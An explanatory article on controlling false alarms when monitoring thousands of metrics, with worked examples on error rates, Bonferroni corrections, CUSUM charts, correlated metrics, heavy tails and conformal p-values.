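# False alarms from monitoring thousands of metrics at once, and how to control them

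## Metrics, alarms and the ways to count their errors

A monitoring system collects measurements from machines or software and raises an alarm when a measurement looks abnormal. Each quantity it records repeatedly over time, such as the error rate of a web service or the free space on a disk, is a metric, which statisticians call a stream. All the metrics, machines or agents under one monitoring system make up its fleet. The system regularly compares each metric with a threshold, and each comparison is a check. Readings fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so a metric sometimes crosses its threshold by chance and causes a false alarm. This rarely happens on a single check, but a large fleet makes millions of checks a day, so the people who run it have to limit the errors across all the checks together.

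*Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, describes three kinds of alert. Tickets go into a queue, email alerts go to a mailing address, and pages go to the pager of the engineer on call, interrupting their work or sleep. Google warns that engineers who receive too many pages start to skim or ignore them, including the real ones. The team that ran Bigtable, one of Google's internal services, received so many alerts that the engineers spent much of their time sorting them and often missed the problems that affected users. They recovered by switching off the email alerts and loosening the performance target for a while, which gave them time to repair the underlying faults. Many of the Bigtable pages had a real cause that needed no urgent action, so they were not false alarms in the statistical sense, but they used up the team's attention in the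 same way.

A company that checks each of its 10,000 metrics once a minute makes 14.4 million checks a day. If its engineers will accept one false page a week, that limit is their false-alarm budget.

### One metric and one threshold

Suppose one of the 10,000 metrics is a service's response time. While the service is healthy, the readings average 200 milliseconds, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 20 milliseconds. The company sets its thresholds three standard deviations from the average, at 140 and 260 milliseconds, and the system raises an alarm when a reading falls outside them.

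Each check tests the assumption, called the null, that the metric is behaving normally. The p-value measures the evidence against the null. The American Statistical Association (2016) informally describes it as the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If healthy readings follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a reading of 250 milliseconds has a p-value of about 0.012, 260 has 0.0027, and 270 has about 0.0005. Because 260 milliseconds is three standard deviations from the mean, an alarm beyond three standard deviations is the same as an alarm at a p-value below 0.0027. The check's false-positive rate, the share of normal checks that raise an alarm, is therefore 0.27%.

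Few real metrics stay around one average all day. *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) gets its p-values from a forecast instead. A model uses past readings to predict a probability distribution for the next one. The p-value is twice the probability of a value at least as far into the nearer tail as the new reading. For a metric such as resource usage, where only high values matter, it is the upper-tail probability, without doubling. Either way, under the null, a p-value of *u* or less must occur with probability at most *u*, for every *u* between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.0027 on the p-value then gives a false-positive rate of at most 0.27%. If a poor forecast breaks this condition, the rate can be higher.

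A false alarm rate of 0.27% means 27 false alarms in 10,000 samples, according to Maghsoodloo's course notes on quality control. *Two Types of Errors When Using SPC*, a text on statistical process control, gives the average wait for a false alarm as 1/0.0027, or about 370 data points. With one check a minute, that is just over six hours. One healthy metric would cause almost four false alarms a day, and 10,000 such metrics would cause about 39,000.

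The rule of three standard deviations comes from the factory, where an inspector watched a single process. In the 1920s and 1930s Walter Shewhart proposed the control chart, on which the inspector plots successive measurements and reacts the first time one falls outside fixed limits. The chart is easy to use, but it uses only the latest reading and may be very slow to reveal a small change (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). In 1954 E. S. Page suggested adding up the evidence from successive readings, which became the CUSUM chart, a running total that raises an alarm when it grows too large. Statisticians working on the separate problem of comparing many things at once had procedures from the early 1950s that limited the probability of even one false positive in a set of tests, but these procedures made real effects harder to find, and many researchers ignored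 them. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that such strictness was often unnecessary and proposed limiting the expected share of false positives among the positive results. One of their examples was screening chemicals for new drugs, where a few false leads do little harm but too many burden the next phase of testing.

### Four error rates for many checks

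Suppose the company checks 100 of its metrics at once, and four have a real fault. The system raises five alarms, two of them false, and misses one of the faulty metrics.

| | No alarm | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal metrics | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| Faulty metrics | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The share of normal metrics that trigger an alarm is easy to confuse with the share of alarms that are false. In this table, the system raised an alarm on 2 of the 96 normal metrics, about 2%, while 2 of its 5 alarms were false, which is 40%. The other 60% of alarms pointed to a real fault, and this share is the precision. An engineer woken by all five alarms cares about the 40%, while a designer who sets thresholds works directly with the 2%.

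These counts describe a single round. An error rate is a probability or an average over many rounds, which a designer can try to guarantee in advance. Let *V* be the number of false alarms in a set of checks and *R* the total number of alarms. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) defines four measures for a system that monitors many streams.

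| Measure | Definition | Question of the engineer on call |
|---|---|---|
| Family-wise error rate (FWER) | P(*V* ≥ 1), the probability of at least one false alarm in the set | Will this set of checks disturb me for nothing at all? |
| Per-family error rate (PFER) | E(*V*), the expected number of false alarms in the set | How many times will it disturb me for nothing? |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | E(*V* / max(*R*, 1)), the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms | How much of my work on alarms will be wasted? |
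| Average run length (ARL) | The expected number of checks before the first false alarm when nothing has changed | How long will I be left in peace while everything works? |

To see how these measures differ, suppose the company checks the same 100 metrics in ten rounds. One round produces the five alarms above, and the other nine produce none. Ten rounds are far too few for a reliable estimate, but they keep the arithmetic simple. One round in ten contained a false alarm, so the estimated FWER is 0.1. The ten rounds contained two false alarms, so the estimated PFER is 0.2 per round. The share of alarms that were false was 0.4 in one round and, by definition, zero in the nine rounds without alarms, so the estimated FDR is the average, 0.04. If false alarms are just as frequent when no metric is faulty, the first one arrives after about ten rounds on average, which is the ARL of the group.

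An FDR of 4% will surprise the engineer who answered five pages and found that two were false. It is this low because the nine silent rounds each count as zero in the average. Benjamini and Hochberg considered averaging only over rounds with at least one alarm, but rejected the idea because no procedure can keep that average below 100% in every situation. When there are no real faults, every alarm is false. Their FDR equals this conditional average multiplied by the probability of any alarm, here 0.4 × 0.1. The result also depends on what the company treats as one set. If all ten rounds count as a single set, it contains five alarms, two of them false, and the false share is 40%. Rebjock and colleagues treat a limit on the FDR as a lower bound on precision, which is a fair description for the engineer only when the set is large enough that it nearly always contains alarms.

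The FDR is never larger than the FWER, because the share of false alarms is at most one and is above zero only when a false alarm has occurred. The FWER is never larger than the PFER. When every metric is normal, the FDR and the FWER are equal, because any alarm makes the share of false alarms 100%. For example, 100 normal metrics with thresholds at three standard deviations have a PFER of 100 × 0.0027 = 0.27 false alarms per round. If the metrics fluctuate independently, the FWER and the FDR are both 1 − 0.9973¹⁰⁰, or about 24%, and the first false alarm arrives after about four rounds on average. Calculating the PFER doesn't require independence, because expected values add up however the metrics are related.

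The FWER soon stops being useful for a long-running system. As the number of checks grows, the probability of at least one false alarm approaches one unless the thresholds become so strict that the system misses most real faults. Rebjock and colleagues chose not to use it for this reason. The company's budget of one false page a week is a limit on the PFER, where the set is all the checks made in a week.

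The ARL comes from control charts and measures the average number of checks before a false alarm. Halme and Koivunen note that a limit on the ARL of each stream approximately fixes the average number of false alarms across all streams in a given period. In the example, 100 metrics with an ARL of 370 checks each produce 100/370 = 0.27 false alarms per round, which is the PFER found above. The ARL alone doesn't determine the share of alarms that are false, because that share also depends on how many real faults the system finds.

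A limit on the ARL can even conflict with a limit on the FDR. If the ARL is finite, a false alarm will eventually occur even when nothing has broken. With no real fault anywhere, every alarm raised at that first moment is false, so the FDR and the FWER both equal one at that time. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove this for any procedure with a finite ARL, and they stress that even a system that runs for 10,000 observations on average before its first false alarm has an FDR of one at that alarm. The system may well have a low FDR at any minute fixed in advance, when an alarm is improbable, but engineers usually check it when an alarm goes off.

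### Precision and the rarity of faults

How many alarms point to a real fault depends on the threshold and on the system's power to detect faults, and it depends just as much on how often faults occur. Bayes' theorem, the rule for reversing a conditional probability, gives the precision:

P(fault | alarm) = P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) / (P(fault) × P(alarm | fault) + P(normal) × P(alarm | normal))

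The vertical bar means "given", so P(alarm | normal) is the false-positive rate. P(fault) is the base rate, the share of checks that are made on a faulty metric.

Suppose 1 check in 10,000 has a fault and the thresholds catch 90% of faults. In a million checks, 100 have a fault and 90 of those raise an alarm. The other 999,900 checks are normal, but 0.27% of them, about 2,700, also raise an alarm. Only 90 of the roughly 2,790 alarms are therefore real, a precision of 3.2%. If 1 check in 100 had a fault and the same thresholds still caught 90% of faults, precision would be 77%. However, Rebjock and colleagues put the proportion of anomalies in practice at typically less than 1%.

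The example also shows that a p-value is not the probability that a metric is healthy. All 2,790 alarms have p-values below 0.0027, yet about 97% of them come from healthy metrics. A p-value is calculated by assuming the null is true, and it does not account for how rare faults are.

People tend to ignore the base rate when they judge such cases by intuition, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it.

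He then applied the same formula to software that watches computers for break-ins. His imaginary site, with a few tens of workstations, writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which leaves traces in about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusive. If the software catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, and 66% of its alarms are real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of its alarms are real. The share of intrusions caught has much less effect. At the lower false-positive rate, 58% of alarms are still real when the software catches only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's performance. He also expected the problem to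 grow, because faster computers write more records while intrusions are unlikely to increase at the same pace.

The argument relies on invented but plausible frequencies, which are easy to replace with others in the formula. It is harder to establish how many false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, so he turned to studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and steel mills. From these he judged that by the time half of all alarms are false, most operators no longer trust the device.

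## Predict the number of false alarms and set thresholds from a budget

The expected number of false alarms is the number of checks on healthy metrics multiplied by the false-positive rate. With thresholds at three standard deviations and nearly every metric healthy, the company's 14.4 million daily checks produce about 38,900 false alarms, or 27 a minute.

A threshold that seems very strict for one metric can still raise far too many false alarms across the fleet. Suppose the company allows each metric one false alarm a year. At one reading a minute, a metric produces 525,600 readings a year, so fewer than two normal readings in a million may cross the threshold. The threshold must therefore be almost 4.8 standard deviations from the average. Ten thousand such metrics would still raise 10,000 false alarms a year, or about 27 a day.

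### How small error rates compound

Let *p* be the false-positive rate and *m* the number of checks on healthy metrics. Each check raises no alarm with probability 1 − *p*. If the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the others, the probability that none raises an alarm is (1 − *p*)ᵐ, and the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ. The expected number of false alarms is *mp*, because each check adds *p* to the total. With a threshold of three standard deviations, the two quantities grow as follows.

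| Checks (*m*) | Expected false alarms (*mp*) | Probability of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 27 | over 99.99% |

The two columns agree for ten checks because two false alarms among so few are very unlikely. Beyond a few hundred checks, only the expected number of false alarms still reflects the engineers' workload.

False alarms also compound when several detectors examine the same thing. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) tested fraud detectors they had built for AI agents that spend money without asking a person each time. Seven detectors, each set to flag 10% of the sessions without fraud, together sent 47% of those sessions to review. Independent detectors would have sent 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The lower figure suggests that the detectors tended to flag the same sessions. This overlap reduces the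 number of sessions sent to review but not the total number of flags, which still averages 7 × 0.1 = 0.7 per session without fraud.

To fix this, they combined the detectors' scores and set a single limit of 10% on false alarms. The combined score flagged 6.5% of new sessions without fraud, and 7.6% and 7.2% in two repetitions with freshly generated traffic. A stricter limit of 1%, for blocking a payment outright, held in one run, where the system blocked 0.9% of clean sessions, but not in the other two, where it blocked 1.9% and 1.5%. Many clean sessions shared the highest possible score, so the only threshold certain to stay under 1% would have blocked nothing. A team can meet a small false-alarm budget only if its scores distinguish between the most extreme readings.

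The number of decisions a detector makes affects the number of false alarms as much as its error rate does. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) compares 11 detectors on a simulated chemical plant and a real test loop that circulates liquid sodium. A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it raises about three false alarms a day, and at 1% about 29. Blakely leaves it to each control room to judge whether three a day is acceptable. One detector scored windows of readings and produced about one score for every 20 from the others, so at 0.1% it would raise a false alarm only about once a week.

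### Correlated metrics raise their alarms in bursts

Metrics in a real fleet are rarely independent. Suppose 100 of the company's metrics depend on one database and always move together. They average 0.27 false alarms per round, the same as 100 independent metrics, but all 100 raise false alarms at once in 0.27% of rounds and none do in the rest. Independent metrics would raise false alarms in 24% of rounds, usually one or two at a time.

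Correlation leaves the expected number unchanged but alters the spread around it. If every pair of alarms has the same correlation *r*, the variance of the number of false alarms *V* in a round is

Var(*V*) = *mp*(1 − *p*) × (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

For the company's 10,000 metrics, the mean is 27 false alarms a minute. If the metrics are independent, the standard deviation is about 5, so nearly every minute has between 15 and 40 false alarms. A correlation of only 0.01 between the alarms on any two metrics raises the standard deviation to 52. The last factor in the formula is then about 101, because the small correlation adds up over 50 million pairs.

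Geneticists met this problem when they began testing thousands of genes at once. *Variance of the number of false discoveries* (Owen, 2005) pointed out that the expected number of false discoveries is easy to calculate, but that dependence between the tests greatly affects the variance of that number. *Statistical tests for the intersection of independent lists of genes* (2012) explains that positive correlation widens the spread of the count and negative correlation narrows it, while the mean is the same in both cases.

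In *Control of the mean number of false discoveries*, Gordon, Glazko and colleagues (2007) measured the effect by simulating 1,255 genes, 125 of which really differed between two groups. They repeated the test on 500 pairs of samples, once with independent genes and once with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair of genes. The standard deviation of the total number of discoveries was about five times larger with correlated genes. Correlations between real genes can be much stronger. In *Diverse correlation structures in gene expression data*, Klebanov and Yakovlev (2007) found averages between 0.84 and 0.97, depending on the data set. They warned that the actual number of false discoveries is then poorly controlled, even when a procedure guarantees the average number.

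Metrics from machines that share a network, a power supply or a software release are likely to move together. An engineer who sets a budget of one false page a week should therefore expect long quiet periods and an occasional burst. If the fleet had 100 groups of 100 metrics, and the metrics in each group moved in perfect step, the same budget would mean a burst of 100 false pages about once every two years.

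Correlation over time has a similar effect within one metric. A response time that drifts above its threshold by chance may stay there for ten minutes and be counted as a crossing at ten successive checks. A system that sends one page for the whole episode will therefore send fewer pages per day than the 38,900 crossings.

### From a weekly budget to a threshold

The same calculation in reverse gives the threshold. The company makes 100.8 million checks a week. If it accepts one false page a week, each check may raise a false alarm with probability 1/100,800,000, or about 10⁻⁸. For a normal distribution with alarms on both sides, the threshold is then 5.73 standard deviations from the mean. For the response time in the earlier example, the limits move from 140 and 260 milliseconds to 85 and 315. If only slow responses matter, the whole probability can be assigned to the upper limit, and the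 threshold falls to 5.61 standard deviations, or 312 milliseconds. Both thresholds are correct only if the normal distribution still describes readings this rare, which is often untrue of real metrics.

One false page a week is an average. If the false pages are independent, about 37% of weeks have none, another 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Three in the first week is not strong evidence that the threshold is wrong.

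The stricter threshold misses many more faults. A fault that adds four standard deviations raises the average response time from 200 to 280 milliseconds. Readings still fluctuate around the new average, so about 84% exceed the old threshold of 260 and only 4% exceed the stricter one of 315.

| Size of fault in standard deviations | Chance of an alarm at one check, threshold 3 | Chance of an alarm at one check, threshold 5.73 |
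|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 84% | 4% |
| 5 | 98% | 23% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 61% |
| 7 | over 99.9% | 90% |

A missed fault may still raise an alarm at a later check. If successive readings are independent and the fault persists, a four-deviation fault takes 24 minutes on average to raise an alarm at the new threshold, compared with just over one minute at the old one. A three-deviation fault takes more than five hours on average at the new threshold.

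In return, engineers can trust the alarms. Suppose, as before, that 1 check in 10,000 is on a faulty metric and every fault adds four standard deviations. At the old threshold, about 1,210 real crossings a day come with 38,900 false ones, so precision is 3%. At the new threshold, only about 60 real crossings a day remain, but with one false crossing a week, precision exceeds 99%.

Faults in a real system vary irregularly in size, and a trial on simulated data can mislead about how many a detector will miss under a given false-alarm budget. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Blakely's best conventional statistical detector flagged essentially every affected reading when an artificial oscillation disturbed the flow in the simulated plant. In the real plant, the best detector of that kind flagged 6%. The two plants also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but it is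 a good reason to measure missed faults on the system the company will actually monitor.

### The Bonferroni and Šidák corrections

The Bonferroni correction divides a permitted error by the number of checks, *m*. It is usually used to limit the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false alarm in the set. If the limit is α, each check raises an alarm only when its p-value is at most α/*m*. The expected number of false alarms is then at most *m* × α/*m* = α, and the probability of at least one can't exceed the expected number. Neither step requires the checks to be independent, so the limit holds however the metrics are related.

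The Šidák correction starts from the exact formula for independent checks. Setting 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ equal to α and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*m*)

To keep the probability of at least one false alarm in 10,000 checks to 5%, Bonferroni allows a false-alarm probability of 5.00 × 10⁻⁶ per check and Šidák allows 5.13 × 10⁻⁶. The resulting thresholds differ by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation. Šidák is slightly more sensitive, but it can exceed the 5% limit if false alarms occur together less often than they would if they were independent. In the worst case, when no two ever occur together, the probability of at least one is 5.13%. Because the differences are so small, Bonferroni is usually the simpler choice for a fleet.

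The choice of which checks to group under one limit matters far more than the choice between the two formulas. If the company applies a 5% limit to each minute's 10,000 checks, it can expect 0.05 × 1,440 = 72 false alarms a day. To keep 95% of weeks free of false pages, it has to divide 5% by the week's 100.8 million checks. This raises the threshold to 6.2 standard deviations, and a single check then catches a fault of four standard deviations only about 1% of the time.

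The Bonferroni correction is often considered too strict, but Gordon and colleagues attribute this to the small values of α that people choose, not to the procedure itself. They propose using it to limit the expected number of false alarms, called the per-family error rate (PFER). Because this limit is a count rather than a probability, it can be 0.6, 1 or 10. The company's threshold for one false page a week is a Bonferroni correction with a PFER limit of 1. The Šidák correction can't be used this way because its formula requires a probability below one.

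Another way to relax the limit is to count a week as a failure only if it contains *k* or more false alarms. According to *Generalizations of the Familywise Error Rate*, the permitted p-value then rises from α/*m* to *k*α/*m*. If the company can tolerate four false pages in a week but wants at most a 5% chance of five or more, it can allow an average of 0.25 false pages a week, five times as many as under the ordinary 5% limit. The threshold drops from 6.2 to just under 6.0 standard deviations. The rule is cautious for independent metrics, where five false pages in a week would be extremely rare at that average, but it also holds for metrics that raise their alarms in bursts.

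Correlation makes the Bonferroni limit on the FWER stricter than it needs to be. In *Observation on F.W.E.R. and F.D.R. for correlated normal*, Das and Bhandari (2020) simulated tests on normally distributed readings that all had the same non-negative correlation. The probability of at least one false positive fell well below the limit, and they suggested adjusting for the correlation to detect more real effects. This adjustment would be a mistake for a team that counts pages, because correlation lowers the chance that a week contains any false page but doesn't change the expected number of false pages. If the company loosened its thresholds to account for the correlation, its engineers would receive more false pages in total, in fewer and larger bursts.

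### Accumulating evidence over several checks

A fixed threshold uses only the latest reading, but a persistent fault affects many readings, and averaging them makes it easier to detect. If the company averages each metric over five minutes and checks only that average, independent fluctuations partly cancel and the standard deviation shrinks by a factor of √5, or 2.24. A fault that shifts the metric by four of the original standard deviations shifts the average by almost nine of the smaller ones. The company also makes only a fifth as many checks, so the threshold for one false page a week is 5.45 of the smaller deviations. The first full five-minute window after the fault begins will almost certainly raise an alarm, so the wait is at most ten minutes instead of an average of 24. The gain is smaller if neighbouring readings rise and fall together.

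The CUSUM chart does this without a fixed window. It keeps a running total *W*, adds the evidence from each new reading, and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative. Halme and Koivunen give the rule as

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + log(*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)))

where *f*₀ and *f*₁ are the probability densities of the reading *x*ₙ before and after the change, and log is the natural logarithm. Let *x* be the number of standard deviations by which a reading exceeds its normal average. For a fault that raises the average by one standard deviation, from 200 to 220 milliseconds in the example, the evidence simplifies to *x* − 0.5. While the service is healthy, each check subtracts 0.5 on average, and the total stays near zero. After the change, each check adds 0.5 on average, and the total climbs until it crosses the alarm threshold *b*. A second total with the signs reversed can watch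 for a fall.

The average run length (ARL) before a false alarm is at least *e*ᵇ. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use a short form of the proof that works with the ratio of the densities instead of its logarithm. Let *L* be the ratio *f*₁(*x*)/*f*₀(*x*) for the latest reading. The running value *M* starts at zero, and each check replaces it with max(*M*, 1) × *L*. While the metric is healthy, *L* averages one, so the expected new value is max(*M*, 1), which is at most *M* + 1. The expected value of *M* therefore grows by at most one per check. An alarm requires *M* to reach *e*ᵇ, which takes at least *e*ᵇ checks on average.

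If the company watched only one metric and accepted one false alarm a week, it would need an ARL of 10,080 checks, the number of minutes in a week. The threshold *b* would be log(10,080) = 9.2. With 10,000 metrics and the same budget, each metric may raise a false alarm only once in 10,000 weeks, so its ARL has to be about 10⁸ checks and *b* rises to 18.4.

The delay after a real change is about *b*/*I*, where *I* is the average evidence per check, or Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a shift of μ standard deviations in a normal distribution, *I* = μ²/2, which is 0.5 for a one-deviation shift. The delay is then about 18 checks for one metric and 37 for the fleet. At a fixed threshold of 5.73, the same shift would take well over a year on average to raise an alarm. Detection would take about 44 checks even at the old threshold of three standard deviations, which produces 38,900 false alarms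 a day.

The delay grows slowly with the number of metrics because, after a one-deviation shift, each check typically multiplies the evidence *M* by about *e*^0.5, or 1.65. A fleet 10,000 times as large needs a threshold on *M* that is 10,000 times as high, which takes about 18 more checks to reach. Each tenfold increase in the number of metrics adds the same 4.6 checks. The table compares this with a fixed threshold, using a budget of one false alarm a week in every row.

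| Metrics in the fleet | Fixed threshold (standard deviations) | Average wait for a four-deviation fault | CUSUM threshold *b* | Approximate delay for a one-deviation shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 2 checks | 9.2 | 18 checks |
| 100 | 4.9 | 5 checks | 13.8 | 28 checks |
| 10,000 | 5.7 | 24 checks | 18.4 | 37 checks |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5 | about 150 checks | 23.0 | 46 checks |

For a fleet 100 times as large, the fixed threshold rises only from 5.7 to 6.5 standard deviations. The wait still grows sixfold, because a single reading has to cross the higher threshold and earlier readings don't count toward it.

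Halme and Koivunen tested the delay formula in simulations with a shift of half a standard deviation. The worst-case delay rose linearly with the logarithm of the ARL, with the predicted slope of 1/*I*. They also cite a proof that, for very long ARLs, no method can have a shorter delay than about log(ARL)/*I*. A better algorithm therefore can't remove the extra delay that comes with monitoring many metrics, as long as it judges each metric by its own readings.

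To allow *q* expected false alarms over *B* checks on each of *K* metrics, Dandapanthula and Ramdas set the threshold on *M* to *KB*/*q*. For the company this is 10,000 × 10,080/1, again about 10⁸. In one of their simulations, 100 streams, 400 checks and a budget of 0.05 gave a threshold of 800,000. The metrics need not be independent, but *L* must average at most one for a healthy metric, even given the past readings of every other metric. If one server's load reliably predicts another's a minute later, a method that ignores the link can break this condition. The guarantee covers the metrics in alarm when the engineers look, not the total number of alarms since monitoring began.

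The true ARL is usually longer than the bound *e*ᵇ, so a somewhat lower *b* would meet the budget. Engineers can look for this lower value by simulation, but for this fleet a direct simulation would typically need about 100 million checks to produce one false alarm.

To set up a CUSUM chart, the company also has to guess the size of the fault. A total designed to detect a one-deviation shift rises by an average of 3.5 per check after a four-deviation fault and raises an alarm after five or six checks. After a fault of less than half a deviation, the total still falls on average, so an alarm may take extremely long. The company can run a second total for each metric, designed for smaller shifts, and give each total half the false-alarm budget. Halving the budget adds log 2 = 0.69 to *b*, which delays the detection of a one-deviation shift by less than two checks. The company can also give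 part of the budget to a fixed threshold, which can catch very large faults at the first reading.

### Dividing the budget between critical and minor metrics

The Bonferroni argument doesn't require equal shares. If metric *i* raises a false alarm with probability *pᵢ* per check, the expected total is the sum of all the *pᵢ*, so the company can divide the budget among the metrics however it likes.

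Suppose 100 of the 10,000 metrics measure whether customers can log in and pay, and the company reserves half the weekly false-alarm budget for them. Each check of these metrics can then have a false-alarm probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 50 times what equal shares would allow. The other 9,900 metrics share the remaining half.

| | Equal shares | 100 critical metrics, half the budget | 9,900 minor metrics, half the budget |
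|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold (standard deviations) | 5.73 | 5.03 | 5.85 |
| Chance of catching a four-deviation fault at one check | 4% | 15% | 3% |
| CUSUM delay for a one-deviation shift | 37 checks | 29 checks | 38 checks |

The critical metrics gain much more than each minor metric loses, because the minor metrics lose only half of an already tiny allowance. For CUSUM charts, each metric gets a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and its threshold rises by minus the logarithm of that weight. Halme and Koivunen describe such thresholds for a slightly different problem, in which each total is used to detect a change in a particular combination of streams. The company's single-metric budget gives *b* = 9.2. A critical metric's weight of 0.005 adds 5.3, and the resulting threshold of 14.5 corresponds to the 29 checks in the table.

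The weights should reflect how much damage a late alarm would do and how often each metric fails. The company has to choose them before it sees the readings. If engineers gave more budget to whichever metric looked suspicious that day, the calculation would no longer limit the number of false pages.

### Deleting and demoting alarms

The company can also reduce false alarms by letting fewer metrics page anyone. If the thresholds stay fixed, deleting half the alarms halves the false pages. If the company instead keeps the same false-alarm budget and loosens the remaining thresholds, detection improves only slightly. With 5,000 metrics, the threshold falls from 5.73 to 5.61 standard deviations, and the chance of catching a four-deviation fault at one check rises from 4% to 5%. A CUSUM chart detects a fault little more than one check sooner, and any fault that shows up only in a metric whose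 alarm was deleted goes unnoticed.

Demoting metrics from pages to tickets loses less information. Google's *Monitoring*, a chapter of a later book on running its services, recommends several levels of severity. A low rate of errors that lasts more than an hour may deserve a ticket, while a service that fails every request needs immediate attention. If the company lets only its 100 critical metrics page the engineer on call, those metrics can use the whole weekly budget. Their fixed threshold falls to 4.9 standard deviations, and each check catches 19% of four-deviation faults. The other 9,900 metrics can have a separate, more generous budget, because a false ticket doesn't wake anyone. At ten false tickets a day, their threshold is just under 5.0, and each check catches 17% of such faults. Both groups detect more faults than they did when every metric could send a page, but the response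 to tickets is slower.

Some alarms duplicate others. When every machine in a service has the same high error rate, Google advises sending one alert for the whole service instead of one per machine. It also advises suppressing alerts about a service when something it depends on, such as a slow database, has already raised one. These rules address the bursts of alarms that correlated metrics cause. Teams have to make sure that the suppression ends when the incident does, or the next fault won't trigger an alert.

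Google also distinguishes metrics for raising alarms from metrics for finding the cause afterwards. A good alarm metric changes dramatically when the system has a problem and hardly at all otherwise. A metric for finding the cause doesn't need to do this, and it can stay on a dashboard without a threshold. One of Google's advertising teams looked after about 50 services and had to check after every alert whether users had noticed anything. The team rebuilt its measurements so that alerts depended directly on each service's performance target for users. Google reports that the false-positive rate fell significantly but gives no figure.

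The choice of metric matters a lot because, in the CUSUM formula, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift. If a metric moves by two standard deviations during a fault instead of one, the delay drops from 37 checks to about nine. Monitoring one metric instead of 10,000, with the same weekly false-alarm budget, would only reduce it from 37 to 18.

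## Check that the thresholds hold for very rare readings

The threshold of 5.73 standard deviations limits the company to one false page a week only if the normal distribution holds for readings that occur once in 100 million checks. At one reading a minute, a healthy metric would produce one about every 190 years. The old threshold of three deviations was easy to verify because each metric should cross it almost four times a day. As a fleet grows, the company has to set thresholds further into the tail, where it has few readings to check them against.

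Suppose the readings actually follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavier tails than the normal distribution, and suppose both distributions have the same standard deviation.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Chance of a crossing, normal | Chance of a crossing, Student t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% | 4.9% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1.2% | 4 |
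| 4 | 0.006% | 0.36% | 56 |
| 5.73 | 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 70,000 |

The curves are hard to tell apart at two standard deviations, but at 5.73 the company would get about 10,000 false crossings a day instead of one a week. To get back to one a week, it would need a threshold of about 56 standard deviations. For the response time in the earlier example, that is 1,300 milliseconds instead of 315.

### From a reading to a p-value

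Rebjock and colleagues use a forecast distribution, which gives a p-value for any reading, however extreme, because the model supplies the whole tail. The method assumes that this tail is right. They tried a simple version on a public set of server measurements, using a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the most recent readings. The share of false alarms did not match their targets precisely. This may be because of the normal shape or because of the dependence between successive readings, which they did not correct for. They also took the smallest p-value across all the metrics at each moment, which makes small values more common than they should be.

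Even normally distributed readings cross the threshold too often if the company estimates their average and spread from a short window. With the last 60 independent readings, a threshold of 5.73 estimated standard deviations produces more than 40 false crossings a week across the fleet, because the estimated spread is sometimes too small. A full-day window reduces this to about 1.2.

The company can avoid assuming any shape by ranking each new reading among past normal ones. If none of the past readings is as high, the plain share is zero, which overstates the evidence. The conformal p-value corrects this by counting the new reading as well. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, studied how it behaves over many tests. When high readings are the suspicious ones, the formula is

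*p* = (1 + number of calibration readings at least as high as the new one) / (*n* + 1)

where the calibration readings are *n* past readings from normal operation. If 24 of 10,000 calibration readings are at least as high as the new one, *p* is 25/10,001, or 0.25%.

The formula assumes that the readings are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 readings is equally likely. A normal new reading is then equally likely to take any rank from first to last, so its p-value is at most *u* with probability at most *u*, whatever the shape of the distribution. The readings can also be scores from a complicated anomaly detector, but *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) stresses that the detector must learn from separate data and stay fixed while it scores the calibration and new readings.

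The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, but the company has only one. Bates and colleagues warn that someone with an "unlucky" set may get too many false alarms every time they use it. If the system raises an alarm only when a reading exceeds all the calibration readings, the true false-positive rate is more than twice the promised rate for about 14% of calibration sets, and more than three times for 5%. If the company instead sets the threshold at the hundredth-highest calibration reading, the true rate typically differs from the promised one by about 10%. Bates and colleagues also constructed stricter p-values that hold for the particular calibration set with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, but the system detects fewer faults when it uses them.

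When many tests share one calibration set, its errors affect them all. Bates and colleagues showed that this invalidates Fisher's test, which combines many p-values to judge whether anything is wrong. With three times as many tests as calibration readings, its false-positive rate is 20.5% instead of the intended 5%.

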